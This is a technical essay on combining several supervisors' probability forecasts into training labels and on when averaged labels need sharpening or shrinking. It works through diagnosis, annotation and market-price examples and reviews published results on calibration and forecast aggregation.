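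### Random error, the mean and the median

So far every supervisor has used the evidence perfectly. People are less consistent. The same annotator may give 67% one day and 98% another to a case that deserves 90%.

Those figures come from adding errors of −1.5 and +1.5 to the log-odds of 90%. The errors cancel in log-odds, but the probabilities average only 82%, because the low forecast is 23 points below 90% and the high one only 8 above. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives this pull towards 50% as its first reason for sharpening. Averaging the log-odds instead would have recovered the 90%. The median would also have recovered it in a large group whose errors were spread evenly around zero, because half of the supervisors would be above 90% and half below, however far off the low forecasts were.

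The second reason is that forecasters allow for their own ignorance, which is the problem of separate evidence again. This makes everyone's forecast less extreme, so it affects the mean, the median and the average log-odds alike. Baron and colleagues point out that the median can therefore help, in principle, to distinguish the two causes.

Suppose the event happens on 90% of a set of questions. If the median forecast was 90% and the mean was 82%, random error explains the whole gap, and switching to the median would be enough. If the median was 80% and the mean 75%, random error and the forecasters' ignorance of one another's evidence probably both contribute. The median needs a sharpening factor of 1.58 in log-odds to reach 90%, which reflects the evidence they didn't share. The mean needs a factor of 2, and random error accounts for the difference between the two factors.

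This test requires known outcomes. It also can't distinguish separate evidence from timidity shared by all the supervisors, because shared timidity would lower the median too. For yes-or-no votes, the median is no use because it is just the majority answer.

The two causes can also require corrections in opposite directions. Random error in log-odds pulls the mean towards 50%, while averaging forecasts based on separate evidence leaves it too close to the base rate. Satopää and Ungar use the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. If two forecasters both said 30% based on separate evidence, the pooled probability is 42%. If instead the 30% is an average of forecasts with log-odds errors of plus or minus 1.5, the underlying probability is only 21%. A developer who knew only the average and the base rate couldn't tell whether to raise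 or lower the forecast.

### When disagreement calls for shrinking

Random error pulls an average towards 50%, but can also make the average too extreme. In a small group the errors don't cancel, so an extreme average is partly luck, and correcting for that means making it less extreme.

The effect is easiest to see when the error is added directly to the probability, so that it has no pull towards the middle. Suppose the true probability is 30% on half of the questions and 70% on the rest, and two supervisors each miss it by exactly 20 points, up or down at random. A supervisor then says 10%, 50% or 90%. When both say 90%, the true probability must be 70%, and both happen to have missed on the high side. In general, if θ is the true probability, σ² is the variance of each supervisor's error, and the errors are independent, the slope of the outcome on the average is

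Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + σ²/N),

which is always below 1. Here it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 0.67.

The slope formula for calibrated supervisors would have given 1.33 for the same forecasts. It isn't wrong, but its assumption fails, since a supervisor who says 90% here is right only 70% of the time. Calibrated supervisors could have produced exactly the same forecasts, in the same combinations and just as often:

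| The two forecasts | Average | Right answer if both supervisors are calibrated | Right answer if both add random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 95% and 85% are one possible pair of values. They average to 90%, as calibration requires, because a supervisor who says 90% is paired equally often with a colleague who says 90% and one who says 50%. Disagreement shows that an average probably needs correcting, but the forecasts are the same for both columns on the right, so we need outcomes to find the direction of the correction.

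When supervisors' errors are in log-odds, both the pull towards the middle and the element of luck affect the average, and which is larger depends on the number of supervisors. Suppose the true probabilities are again 30% and 70%, but each supervisor's log-odds are off by 1.5 in either direction. With two supervisors the slope is 0.45, so their average needs heavy shrinking. With nine the two effects happen to cancel and the slope is 1.0. With fifty it is 1.4, so the average needs sharpening. Two developers with equally noisy annotators could therefore need opposite corrections if one has two annotators per example and the other has fifty.

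Satopää and colleagues think it rather implausible that forecasters of world events differ only through error, because that would mean they were all trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes. They think differences in information, including differences in which facts people choose to use, are often the more important cause. That seems right for elections and wars, where one person has read the polls and another knows the region. It is less obvious for annotators who all look at the same photograph for a few seconds, and who may differ mainly through small independent mistakes. Both causes can also be present at once. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* finds that when zero-centred error distorts forecasts based on different information, central averages usually remain inefficient, even as the group becomes very large.

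### Overconfident supervisors

Some supervisors are overconfident. Suppose the two supervisors from the earlier example, who see separate signals and are each right 80% of the time, overstate their evidence and say 94% or 6%. Each is badly overconfident individually, but when both say 94%, the event happens 94% of the time, and when they disagree, their average is 50%, which is also correct. Their average is calibrated because the overstatement offsets the caution that averaging introduces. If they had both seen the same signal, they would always agree, and an average of 94% should have been 80%.

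Tammet and colleagues give the general rule for two supervisors who each overstate their log-odds by a factor of k. If the supervisors have separate evidence and the base rate is 50%, their average log-odds should be multiplied by 2/k. The average therefore needs no correction when k is 2 and should be shrunk by a third when k is 3.

The slope formula extends in the same way. Let b be the slope of the outcome on a single supervisor's forecast, which is 1 for a calibrated supervisor and below 1 for an overconfident one. If b is the same for all the supervisors and their forecasts average to the base rate in the long run, the earlier derivation goes through with b carried along:

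slope = b × (1 + W / Var(A)).

For the supervisors who say 94%, b is 0.68 and the bracketed term is 1.47, so their product is 1. For those who missed by 20 points, b is 0.5 and the bracketed term is 1.33, which gives the 0.67 found above. Disagreement between supervisors always raises the slope, and individual overconfidence lowers it. Developers can measure disagreement from the labels, but they need outcomes to measure overconfidence.

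The benefit of adding supervisors runs out quickly. If their forecasts are equally variable and any two have a correlation of r, the bracket equals N / (1 + (N − 1)r), which can never exceed 1/r. Suppose b is 0.6:

| Supervisors | Slope if r = 0.5 | Slope if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| Very many | 1.20 | 0.75 |

At the lower correlation, five supervisors give a calibrated average and ten give a slightly cautious one. At the higher correlation, the average stays overconfident no matter how many supervisors the developers hire.

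Experts who state whole probability distributions behave similarly. Hora (2004) showed in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* that averaging the distributions of calibrated experts can only make calibration worse. But with data from a large study of risks, he found that an equal-weight average of overconfident experts could be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly up to five or six experts and only modestly after that, as one would expect if their judgments were correlated.

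*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* finds that the average of experts' probability distributions tends towards underconfidence as their central estimates spread apart, but remains overconfident when the experts are overconfident and not very diverse. It proposes discarding the highest and lowest forecasts to narrow an average that is too wide, and discarding the middle forecasts to widen one that is too narrow. On US and European surveys of professional economic forecasters, these trimmed averages could outperform the plain one. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), meteorologists have had success with another method, the spread-adjusted linear pool, which rescales the spread of each forecaster's distribution before averaging.

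Machine-learning models can be overconfident because they are overfit, meaning that they have learned accidents of their training data along with the real patterns. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* analyses what happens when developers average such models. Its main example is the random forest, which pools hundreds of overfit decision trees. In the paper's theoretical model, prediction intervals from the mean are too wide and contain the outcome too often, while intervals from the median are too narrow and contain it too rarely. This is another reason to be careful with the comparison that Baron and colleagues suggest, because when the supervisors are overfit, a median that is more confident than the mean may have avoided the effect of random error or may just be overconfident.

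## Comparing what the supervisors knew with what the model sees

An average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree, but a model trained on that average may not be. Suppose two doctors read a patient's scan and blood test, and each estimates the chance of appendicitis. A model is trained on the average of their estimates but sees only the scans. Among patients whose scans look alike, the blood test raises the doctors' estimates for some and lowers them for others. The model can't tell these patients apart, so it learns the mean of the estimates. If the doctors are calibrated, that mean is the correct probability for anyone who has seen only the scan, and moving it closer to 0 or 1 would make the model overconfident.

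A model that saw everything the doctors saw could reproduce their average estimate for each patient, including its caution. Developers therefore need to compare the evidence behind the labels with the model's input before they increase its confidence.

### Why private evidence can cancel out

Y is the outcome, Xᵢ is supervisor i's forecast, and M is the information in the model's input. E[Y | M] is the average of Y over all cases with the same model input, which is the correct probability given that input. A flexible model with enough data outputs the expected label given its input, so its output q is the average of E[Xᵢ | M] over the supervisors. *Distillation of Discrete Diffusion by Exact Conditional Distribution Matching* (2025) derives the same result for a student model, which learns from another model's outputs, when the student's input is noisier than its teacher's.

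Satopää and Ungar show that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it is the correct probability given some set of information. Call that set Fᵢ, so that Xᵢ = E[Y | Fᵢ]. If Fᵢ contains everything in M, and perhaps more, the law of iterated expectations gives

E[Xᵢ | M] = E[ E[Y | Fᵢ] | M ] = E[Y | M].

Over cases that look alike to a less informed person, a better-informed person's correct forecasts average to the less informed person's correct forecast. When this holds for every supervisor, q is an average of numbers that all equal E[Y | M]. The model is then calibrated, however much private evidence the supervisors held and however often they disagreed.

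The law is standard, but applying it here to averaged supervision is a new derivation, not a published theorem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) prove a closely related result in *The Illusion of Certainty* for a single teacher with extra information. They show that, under squared error, the best prediction of the teacher's chance of success from the student's input alone is the student's own chance of success.

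Sharpening such a model can only make its predictions worse. If q is the correct probability given the input, replacing it with another number r raises the expected Brier score by the average of (q − r)². This follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem that Neyman proves.

At the other extreme, M contains everything in every Fᵢ. The model can then work out each supervisor's forecast from its own input, so q is the average of those forecasts. The slope formula for calibrated supervisors, which turns their disagreement into a sharpening factor, applies to the model unchanged.

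Most projects fall between these extremes, and one equation covers them all:

E[Y | M] − q = average over supervisors of E[Y − Xᵢ | M].

The left side is the correction the model needs, and the right side is the supervisors' average forecast error, as predicted from the model's input. A calibrated supervisor who used everything in M adds nothing to that error.

The supervisors must have used the information, not just seen it. Suppose the base rate of a disease is 50% and a scan is right 80% of the time. Two doctors see the scan. One uses it and says 80% when it is positive, while the other ignores it and always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their average after a positive scan is 65%, so a model that sees the scan learns to predict 65% instead of 80%.

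### Four versions of one diagnosis

Suppose half of the patients have appendicitis. A scan, a blood test and a physical examination are each right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill, and their errors are independent. Each positive result multiplies the odds of appendicitis by 4. In every row below, every result the model sees is positive. The last column applies the slope formula to the model's output, using the disagreement between the doctors.

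| The model sees | The two doctors saw | Model's output | Correct probability | Output after the slope formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan and blood test | One saw the scan, the other the blood test | 80% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Scan | One saw the scan, the other the blood test | 70.4% | 80% | 80% |
| Scan | Both saw the scan and the blood test | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Scan | Both saw the scan; one also saw the blood test, the other the examination | 80% | 80% | 84% |

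When the model sees both positive tests, it knows that each doctor will say 80%, so it outputs 80% instead of 94.1%.

When the model sees only the scan and one doctor saw only the blood test, the model has to predict what that doctor will say. The blood test is positive for 68% of patients with a positive scan (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the doctor who saw the blood test says 80% for those patients and 20% for the rest, which averages 60.8%. The doctor who saw the scan always says 80%, and the mean of 80% and 60.8% is 70.4%. All of the excess caution comes from the doctor who did not see the scan. If only one doctor in a panel of ten had not seen the scan, the model would output 78%.

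If each doctor saw both the scan and the blood test, they say 94.1% for the 68% of patients whose blood test is also positive and 50% for the others. These estimates average 80% across all the patients, as the law of iterated expectations requires.

In the last row the doctors disagree about 32% of patients, so their average is too cautious as a forecast. The model trained on it is still correct, because the errors in the average cancel among patients with positive scans:

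| Blood test and examination | Share of patients with a positive scan | Doctors' average | Correct probability given all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 52% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| One positive, one negative | 32% | 72.1% | 80% |
| Both negative | 16% | 50% | 20% |
| All of these patients | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The average is too low for 84% of these patients and far too high for the remaining 16%, because it counts the positive scan twice. A model given only the scan can't separate the two groups, so it learns the overall mean.

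The slope formula measures the disagreement but not its source. In the last row it gives a factor of 1.13 on the probability scale, which raises a correct 80% to 84%. The error grows with the size of the panel. If a great many doctors all saw the scan and each had a private test, the formula would give 1.31 and raise the output to 89%, although the correct answer would still be 80%.

The formula can also correct too little. Suppose one doctor saw the scan, the other saw the blood test, and the model sees only a positive physical examination. When the examination is positive, each doctor's forecast averages 60.8%, so the model outputs 60.8%. The formula raises this to 66%, well short of the correct 80%.

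### Doctors, annotators and market prices

Doctors who label cases for a model have often talked to the patient and felt the abdomen, while the model receives only the scan. If the doctors also studied the scan carefully, their extra knowledge is no reason to make the model more confident than their averaged labels. But if they read only a radiologist's two-line summary, the scan may contain details that never influenced the labels, and the model's output is then likely to be too cautious.

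*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether experts use information that a model's input lacks. The test pairs patients whose inputs are nearly identical and randomly swaps the experts' decisions within the pairs. If the experts knew nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions fit better than almost all of the swapped versions, the experts had other information. Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency physicians' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the physicians used information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate.

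That shows that the experts knew something extra, but not that they used everything in the model's input. If outcomes were recorded, developers can check whether they did by testing whether the model's input predicts the experts' errors. It does for the doctor who saw only the blood test. Among patients with positive scans, that doctor's forecasts average 61%, but 80% of the patients are ill.

Annotators who skim often know less than the model. Suppose a model reads whole research papers, and annotators estimate whether each result will replicate. The methods and the statistics are independent signals, each right 80% of the time. If one annotator reads only the methods and the other only the statistics, both estimate 80% when both signals look good, and the model learns to output their average, 80%. The correct probability given both signals is 94%, so sharpening the model's output helps.

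If both annotators read only the methods, the model outputs 80% whenever the methods look sound, whatever the statistics show. The correct probability is 94% if the statistics look good and 50% if they look bad. But the model is calibrated, because 80% of the papers whose methods look sound replicate. Sharpening all of its forecasts for these papers would therefore raise its expected loss. To use the statistics properly, the model needs labels that reflect them, such as the results of replications.

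A market price used as a label usually reflects more information than the model sees. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket, a prediction market. The models saw each question with a few paragraphs of news, whereas the traders could read anything. If the price is calibrated and the traders took account of the same news, the expected price given that news is the correct probability. The model's forecasts should therefore be less extreme than the prices.

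Levy's results fit this account. Training reduced the models' cross-entropy against the prices from 0.98–1.66 to 0.31–0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored 0.62 when given the same summaries. The models with 7 billion parameters finished no better than those with 1.5 billion, and Levy concludes that the short summaries were the bottleneck. These scores measure how well the models predicted prices, so they don't show whether the forecasts were calibrated against events.

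Price labels have a drawback when the model notices something that traders missed. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training only on market predictions makes it difficult to build a model that beats the market. If the traders overlooked a court filing that the model can read, the price won't reflect it, and neither will the forecast of a model trained to predict the price.

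### Inherited calibration error

When a student sees the same input as its teacher, it can copy the teacher's errors exactly. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a strong model that trains on a weaker model's labels, and give a limit on how far the two models' calibration errors can differ. They add up the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over all the classes, so for a yes-or-no question their measure is twice the expected calibration error. Write D for the average KL divergence of the student's output from the teacher's. The theorem is

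|student's error − teacher's error| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−D)).

If D is 0, the two models give the same answers and have the same error. The limit loosens quickly as D grows. If the teacher always gives 80% and the student always gives 74%, D is about 0.01, and under the theorem their expected calibration errors can differ by up to 10 percentage points.

As stated, the theorem is false. Calibration error compares a forecast with how often the event happens when the model gives that forecast. The proof instead uses how often the event happens given the whole input. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) gives an example where this matters. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, and the event never happens in the first kind and always happens in the second. A teacher that says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. A student that says 49% for the first kind and 51% for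 the second has an expected calibration error of 0.49. D is 0.0002, so the theorem would allow the two calibration errors to differ by at most 0.014.

The proof does limit a different quantity, the average distance between a model's output and the correct probability given the input. If the student stays close to the teacher, its distance can't be much smaller or larger than the teacher's. This is arguably the more useful result for a developer deciding whether to sharpen, because small changes in a model's forecasts can't change the distance much.

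Yao and colleagues tested inheritance with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. The models learned to pick which of two chatbot replies was preferred. The study used 4,000 examples for training on true labels, 4,000 for the weak model to label and 4,000 for testing. The stronger students tended to have larger calibration errors. With more passes through the weak labels, the students' accuracy and calibration error both moved towards the teacher's. Calibration improved because the teachers were fairly well calibrated, with errors of 0.049 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.042 for the smallest GPT-2 model. But the largest GPT-2 model eventually became less accurate than its teacher, which scored 90.95%.

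Each student had one teacher and saw the same text, so the experiments don't test the caution that comes from averaging several supervisors. The theorem also doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, and it is uninformative when the student sees less than the teacher. In the version of the diagnosis where both doctors saw the scan and the blood test, D is 0.13. The theorem's upper bound on the model's expected calibration error would be 0.34, but the actual error is zero.

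### When the assumptions fail

A model trained on the average of supervisors who make random errors can be calibrated even though the supervisors aren't. In the earlier example, two supervisors each missed true probabilities of 30% or 70% by 20 points at random, so their average needed shrinking toward 50%. A model that can tell the two kinds of question apart trains on thousands of examples of each, so the errors cancel and it learns 30% and 70%.

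If the errors are 1.5 in log-odds instead, they still pull the average towards 50%. The model outputs 63% on questions where 70% is correct, just as an unlimited panel would. It therefore needs a sharpening factor of 1.57 on the probability scale, but the average of two such supervisors needs shrinking. A developer who fitted the correction to the labels and applied it to the model would move its forecasts in the wrong direction.

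The model learns a weaker version of its supervisors' systematic miscalibration. Suppose both doctors saw the scan and the blood test but doubled their log-odds, so that they say 99.6% instead of 94.1% when both tests are positive. A model that sees only a positive scan then learns 84% instead of 80%, and its prediction needs shrinking toward 50%. If the doctors halved their log-odds, the model would learn 70%, and its prediction would need sharpening.

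The training method also matters. Cross-entropy minimises the KL divergence from the labels to the model's output (forward KL). *PAST* (2026) gives an extreme example of what forward KL does with private evidence. A student writes a string of random bits and succeeds only if all the bits are the same. Its teacher is given the last bit in advance and writes that bit in every position, so it always succeeds. The student can't predict the bit, so its expected label is 50% at every step. It already gives 0 and 1 a 50% chance each, so training changes nothing.

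Some methods minimise the divergence in the opposite direction (reverse KL). Zhang and colleagues argue that this pushes a student towards its better-informed teacher's certainty. For a yes-or-no forecast, reverse KL is lowest when the student's log-odds equal the mean of the teacher's log-odds. In the appendicitis example, if both doctors see the scan and the blood test, their log-odds are 2.77 for 68% of patients with a positive scan and 0 for the rest. The mean is 1.89, so the model outputs 87% instead of the correct 80%.

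Selecting the labels can cause larger errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the only extra information developers give the teacher makes it more likely to succeed, the student's confidence target is too high on average. Discarding uncertain labels has a similar effect. If a developer removes every patient for whom the doctors said 50%, the remaining patients with positive scans all have labels of 94.1%. The model then learns to output 94.1% for every positive scan, although only 80% of patients with positive scans are ill.

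Zhang and colleagues' experiments give mixed support for their claim that this kind of training worsens overconfidence. They trained two open-weight language models, each taught by a copy of itself that had extra information. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised it from 90% to 97%. But accuracy rose more, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 59 points to 48. The gap also narrowed in the other seven comparisons. Replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's own measured success rate worked much better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's gap on tool-use tasks from 32 points to about −1.

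A weak model may not be able to use all of its input. If it receives a scan and a blood test but can interpret only the scan, the comparison should include only the scan. Sharpening may then be unnecessary, since the supervisors are more likely to have used everything the model uses. But this argument holds only if the model learns the correct mean label for the cases it can't tell apart. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities may still be poorly calibrated. In one of Levy's examples, a news summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire question had already resolved to yes, and the model answered 100% while the market stood at 0.6%. A model that had learned how often such summaries are wrong would have been less certain.

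With little data, averaged supervision can be better than outcomes even when both have the correct expected value. Among patients with positive scans, outcomes have a variance of 0.16, while the forecasts of doctors who saw both tests have a variance of 0.04. The model therefore needs about four times as many outcomes as forecasts to estimate the 80% with the same precision.

Levy found a similar advantage in a simulation with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model trained on the answers. Another trained on simulated outcomes of 0 or 100, where the answer was the percentage chance of 100. After 512 examples, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for correct formatting. Levy later acknowledged that a flaw in the training algorithm weakens the results for the model trained on outcomes.

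*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) mixes the two kinds of label to predict whether company mergers will go through. The market's probability gets a weight of 30% when a deal is announced, and the weight falls to zero as the deal nears resolution. The market's probability comes from a week after the forecast, so it can reflect everything the model saw and another week of news. If that probability is calibrated, mixing it with the outcome reduces noise without making the model too cautious. If it is 10 points too low, a 30% weight makes the training target 3 points too low.

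## Choosing how far to sharpen

If developers have compared the supervisors' evidence with the model's input and still expect the forecasts to be too cautious, they have to choose which average to start from, then which probability to move it away from, and then by what factor. The factor comes last because the best factor depends on the average, and because moving away from the wrong probability can push the forecast in the wrong direction whatever the factor.

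### The formula and its equivalents in machine learning

Write L(p) for the log-odds of a probability p, and d for the sharpening factor. The simplest formula multiplies the log-odds of the average forecast:

L(sharpened) = d × L(average).

An average of 70% has log-odds of 0.85. A factor of 1.73 raises them to 1.47, which is a probability of 81%. This is the Karmarkar equation, and it always moves forecasts away from 50%. To move them away from a base rate b instead, one multiplies only the distance from the base rate:

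L(sharpened) = L(b) + d × (L(average) − L(b)).

If b is 50%, L(b) is 0 and the formulas agree. If b is 90%, its log-odds are 2.20, so an average of 70% lies 1.35 below it. A factor of 1.73 increases that distance to 2.34, which gives log-odds of −0.14, or a probability of 47%. The same forecast and factor therefore give 81% when the centre is 50% and 47% when it is 90%.

Machine-learning developers already use this formula under another name. Platt scaling is a standard way to turn a classifier's score into a calibrated probability. It fits a slope and an intercept by logistic regression, so that

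L(new probability) = slope × score + intercept.

If the score is the log-odds of a forecast, the slope is the sharpening factor d and the intercept is (1 − d) × L(b). For example, sharpening by a factor of 2 around a base rate of 90% gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of −2.20. Any fitted slope other than 1 implies a centre, the one probability that the formula leaves unchanged. The log-odds of the centre are the intercept divided by (1 − slope).

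Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can only sharpen forecasts away from 50%. The log-odds of a two-class model are the difference between its two logits, so dividing the logits by a temperature T multiplies the log-odds by 1/T. A factor of 1.73 corresponds to a temperature of 0.58. The fixed centre is a serious limitation for rare events. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5% and the average forecast is 20%, so the supervisors have found evidence for it. A temperature of 0.58 lowers the forecast to 8%, but sharpening away from the base rate by the same factor raises it to 44%.

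### Which average to start from

Developers can choose among the mean, the median and the average log-odds only if they kept each supervisor's probability, not just the averaged labels.

The average of the log-odds has the best theoretical justification, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. If N supervisors have completely separate evidence, setting d = N and centring on the base rate gives exactly the pooled probability. The average of the probabilities lacks this property, and random error pulls it towards 50%.

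However, one extreme forecast can dominate the average log-odds. Suppose five supervisors give forecasts of 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 99.9%. The median is 70%, the mean is 74%, and the average log-odds correspond to 88%. A single forecast of 100% would make the average log-odds infinite. Developers can limit the effect of extreme forecasts by using the median or by capping every forecast at, for example, 1% and 99%, which lowers the 88% to 82%. A unanimous vote also gives infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add half a vote to each side, which turns ten votes out of ten into 95%.

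In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) compared these averages on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, giving more weight to recent forecasts. Before any sharpening, log loss was 0.392 for the mean of the probabilities, 0.381 for the median and 0.370 for the average log-odds. In hindsight, the best sharpening factors were 1.60 for the mean and 1.55 for the average log-odds. These factors were close, but they can differ much more when supervisors disagree widely, so a factor fitted to one average shouldn't be applied to another.

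### The base rate as the centre

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, define sharpening as movement away from the base rate. Their example is Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast there is bolder than a 30% forecast because it is further from the base rate, although it would count as less bold if measured from 50%.

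Their argument for this centre is that an average counts the base rate too heavily. Suppose nobody knows how often a new type of loan defaults, and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The base rate for a single loan is then 50%, and someone who has seen h defaults among n loans should put the chance of the next default at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Two forecasters each see two different loans, and all four default. Each forecaster says 75%, giving equal weight to the base rate and to the loans they saw. The average of their forecasts is also 75%, so it still gives the base rate half the weight. Someone who had seen all four loans would give the base rate only a third of the weight and would say 83%.

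Now suppose that one of the two loans each forecaster saw was the same loan:

| The two forecasts | Average | Right answer if they saw four different loans | Right answer if they had one loan in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

The common loan reduces the correction when both forecasters say 75%, and reverses it when one says 75% and the other 50%. In the second case, the forecaster at 75% saw two defaults, so the common loan defaulted and the other forecaster's private loan did not. Two of the three loans therefore defaulted, which gives an answer of 60%. The average, 62.5%, is too high because it counts the common default twice.

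In the published version of this work, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2022), the combined forecast was less extreme than the plain average in 18% to 73% of cases on several public data sets. These reversals were much more common when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

Sharpening an average can mislead when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence say 2% and 40%. Their average is 21%, but the pooled probability is only 11%, because 2% is almost as far below 10% in log-odds as 40% is above it, so the two nearly cancel. Sharpening the average away from the base rate by a factor of 1.73 in log-odds would give 33%. If both forecasters had said 21%, the average would have been the same, but the pooled probability would have been 39%.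 A developer who has the individual forecasts should therefore check whether they straddle the base rate, and be reluctant to sharpen the plain average if they do. In this example, averaging the log-odds instead gives 10%, close to the pooled probability.

Moving the centre barely changes the forecast when the factor is close to 1. In the 2017 paper, Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three machine-learning models' forecasts for about a million US mortgages, 8.5% of which defaulted. The plain average had a log loss of 0.2347, slightly worse than the best single model's 0.2337. Averaging the log-odds with a factor but no base rate gave 0.2329, and the best version of their method gave 0.2327. The base rate added almost nothing, probably because there was little sharpening to do. The three models had learned from the same records, and their fitted weights add up to a factor of only 1.06.

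The effect was larger on the Metaculus questions, which needed more sharpening. Sevilla found a log loss of 0.351 when sharpening away from 50% and 0.340 when sharpening away from 36%, the share of questions that had resolved to yes. That share came from the same 899 questions, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of using the base rate. Sevilla also found that the share had been fairly stable over time, so it is more plausible that a forecaster could have used it in advance.

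The right centre is the forecasters' common starting point, which may differ from the long-run frequency. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example with a base rate of 80% and two forecasters who each say 89% based on separate evidence. Adding their log-odds gives 98.5%, which counts the base rate twice. Subtracting it once gives 94.1%. The arithmetic is the same if the base rate is 50% and both forecasters reached 80% by reading the same newspaper article before finding evidence of their own. The centre for this question should then be 80%, and a developer who knows only the long-run frequency would use 50% and sharpen too much.

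Asking the supervisors one more question can reveal that starting point. Peker and Wilkening ask each forecaster for a probability and a guess at the average of everyone else's. Suppose the shared starting point is 70%, and the average forecast tends to be 79% when the event happens and 49% when it doesn't. A forecaster at 60% then expects the others to average 67%, because 0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 49% = 67%, and one at 80% expects 73%. Forecasters on both sides expect the others to be closer to the starting point than they are, and only someone at exactly 70% expects the others to agree. So Peker and Wilkening fit a straight line to the guesses and use the point where guess and forecast are equal as the centre. They report better calibration across 910 tasks, including science statements and the prices of artworks, but they typically had 80 or more people per task. With three or five annotators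 per example, the line would be far too uncertain to use for each example separately.

### A factor that limits the worst case

Without outcomes, the factor has to come from assumptions about how much evidence the supervisors share. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that does reasonably well however much the experts' evidence overlaps. They score each rule by its approximation ratio, which is the share of the possible improvement in expected squared error that the rule achieves, where 0 means doing no better than always stating the base rate and 1 means doing as well as using all the experts' evidence perfectly.

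An example shows why the answer is a compromise. Ten experts forecast the sum of ten numbers, each zero on average. If each expert sees a different number, the best factor is 10. If the ten numbers are copies of one number that every expert sees, each expert already knows the sum and the best factor is 1. A factor of 1.82 achieves a ratio of 0.33 in both situations, and any other factor does worse in one of them.

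In some situations, no formula works. If two experts each see a random bit, and the event happens when the bits differ, each expert says 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden exclude such cases with a condition they call projective substitutes. For any two groups of experts, A and B, it requires that telling both groups what one more expert knows never makes A worse at predicting the forecast B would make from its pooled evidence. The two-bit example violates this condition. At first, expert 1 can predict expert 2's forecast perfectly, because it is always 50%. Once both know expert 1's bit, expert 2's forecast becomes either 0% or 100%, and expert 1 can't tell which.

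A simpler condition, that each additional expert improves the best forecast by less than the one before, is too weak. Neyman and Roughgarden used a cryptographic method for splitting a secret among several people to build a case that meets this condition but in which no rule beats picking an expert at random.

Under projective substitutes, they take the plain average of n experts and move it away from the base rate by a factor of

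d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

| Experts | Factor | Guaranteed ratio with this factor | Guaranteed ratio of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 0.026 | 0.019 |

As the number of experts grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. For two experts, no rule of any kind can guarantee more than 0.76. For larger groups, the best guarantee is unknown. With ten experts, for example, the proofs don't rule out another fixed factor that guarantees up to 0.33.

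The guarantees are low for large groups because they cover the least favourable overlap, which may be very different from the developer's own case. If the forecasts are calibrated and equally variable, the factor in effect assumes that the correlation between any two of them is about 0.55 for two experts and 0.58 for very many, because the slope formula gives the same factor at those values. Supervisors who read the same documents could easily have a correlation of 0.8, and then even an unlimited number of them would need a factor of only 1.25.

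The theorem also applies the factor on a different scale from the usual one. It covers forecasts of real-valued quantities, such as economic growth, and the factor moves their plain mean away from a known prior expectation. Probabilities are a special case in which the event is coded as 1 or 0, but the factor then multiplies the average's distance from the base rate in probability, not in log-odds. With a base rate of 50%, an average of 70% becomes 85%, instead of the 81% that log-odds would give. An average of 95% would become 128%, so the developer would have to cut it to 100% and risk an infinite log loss.

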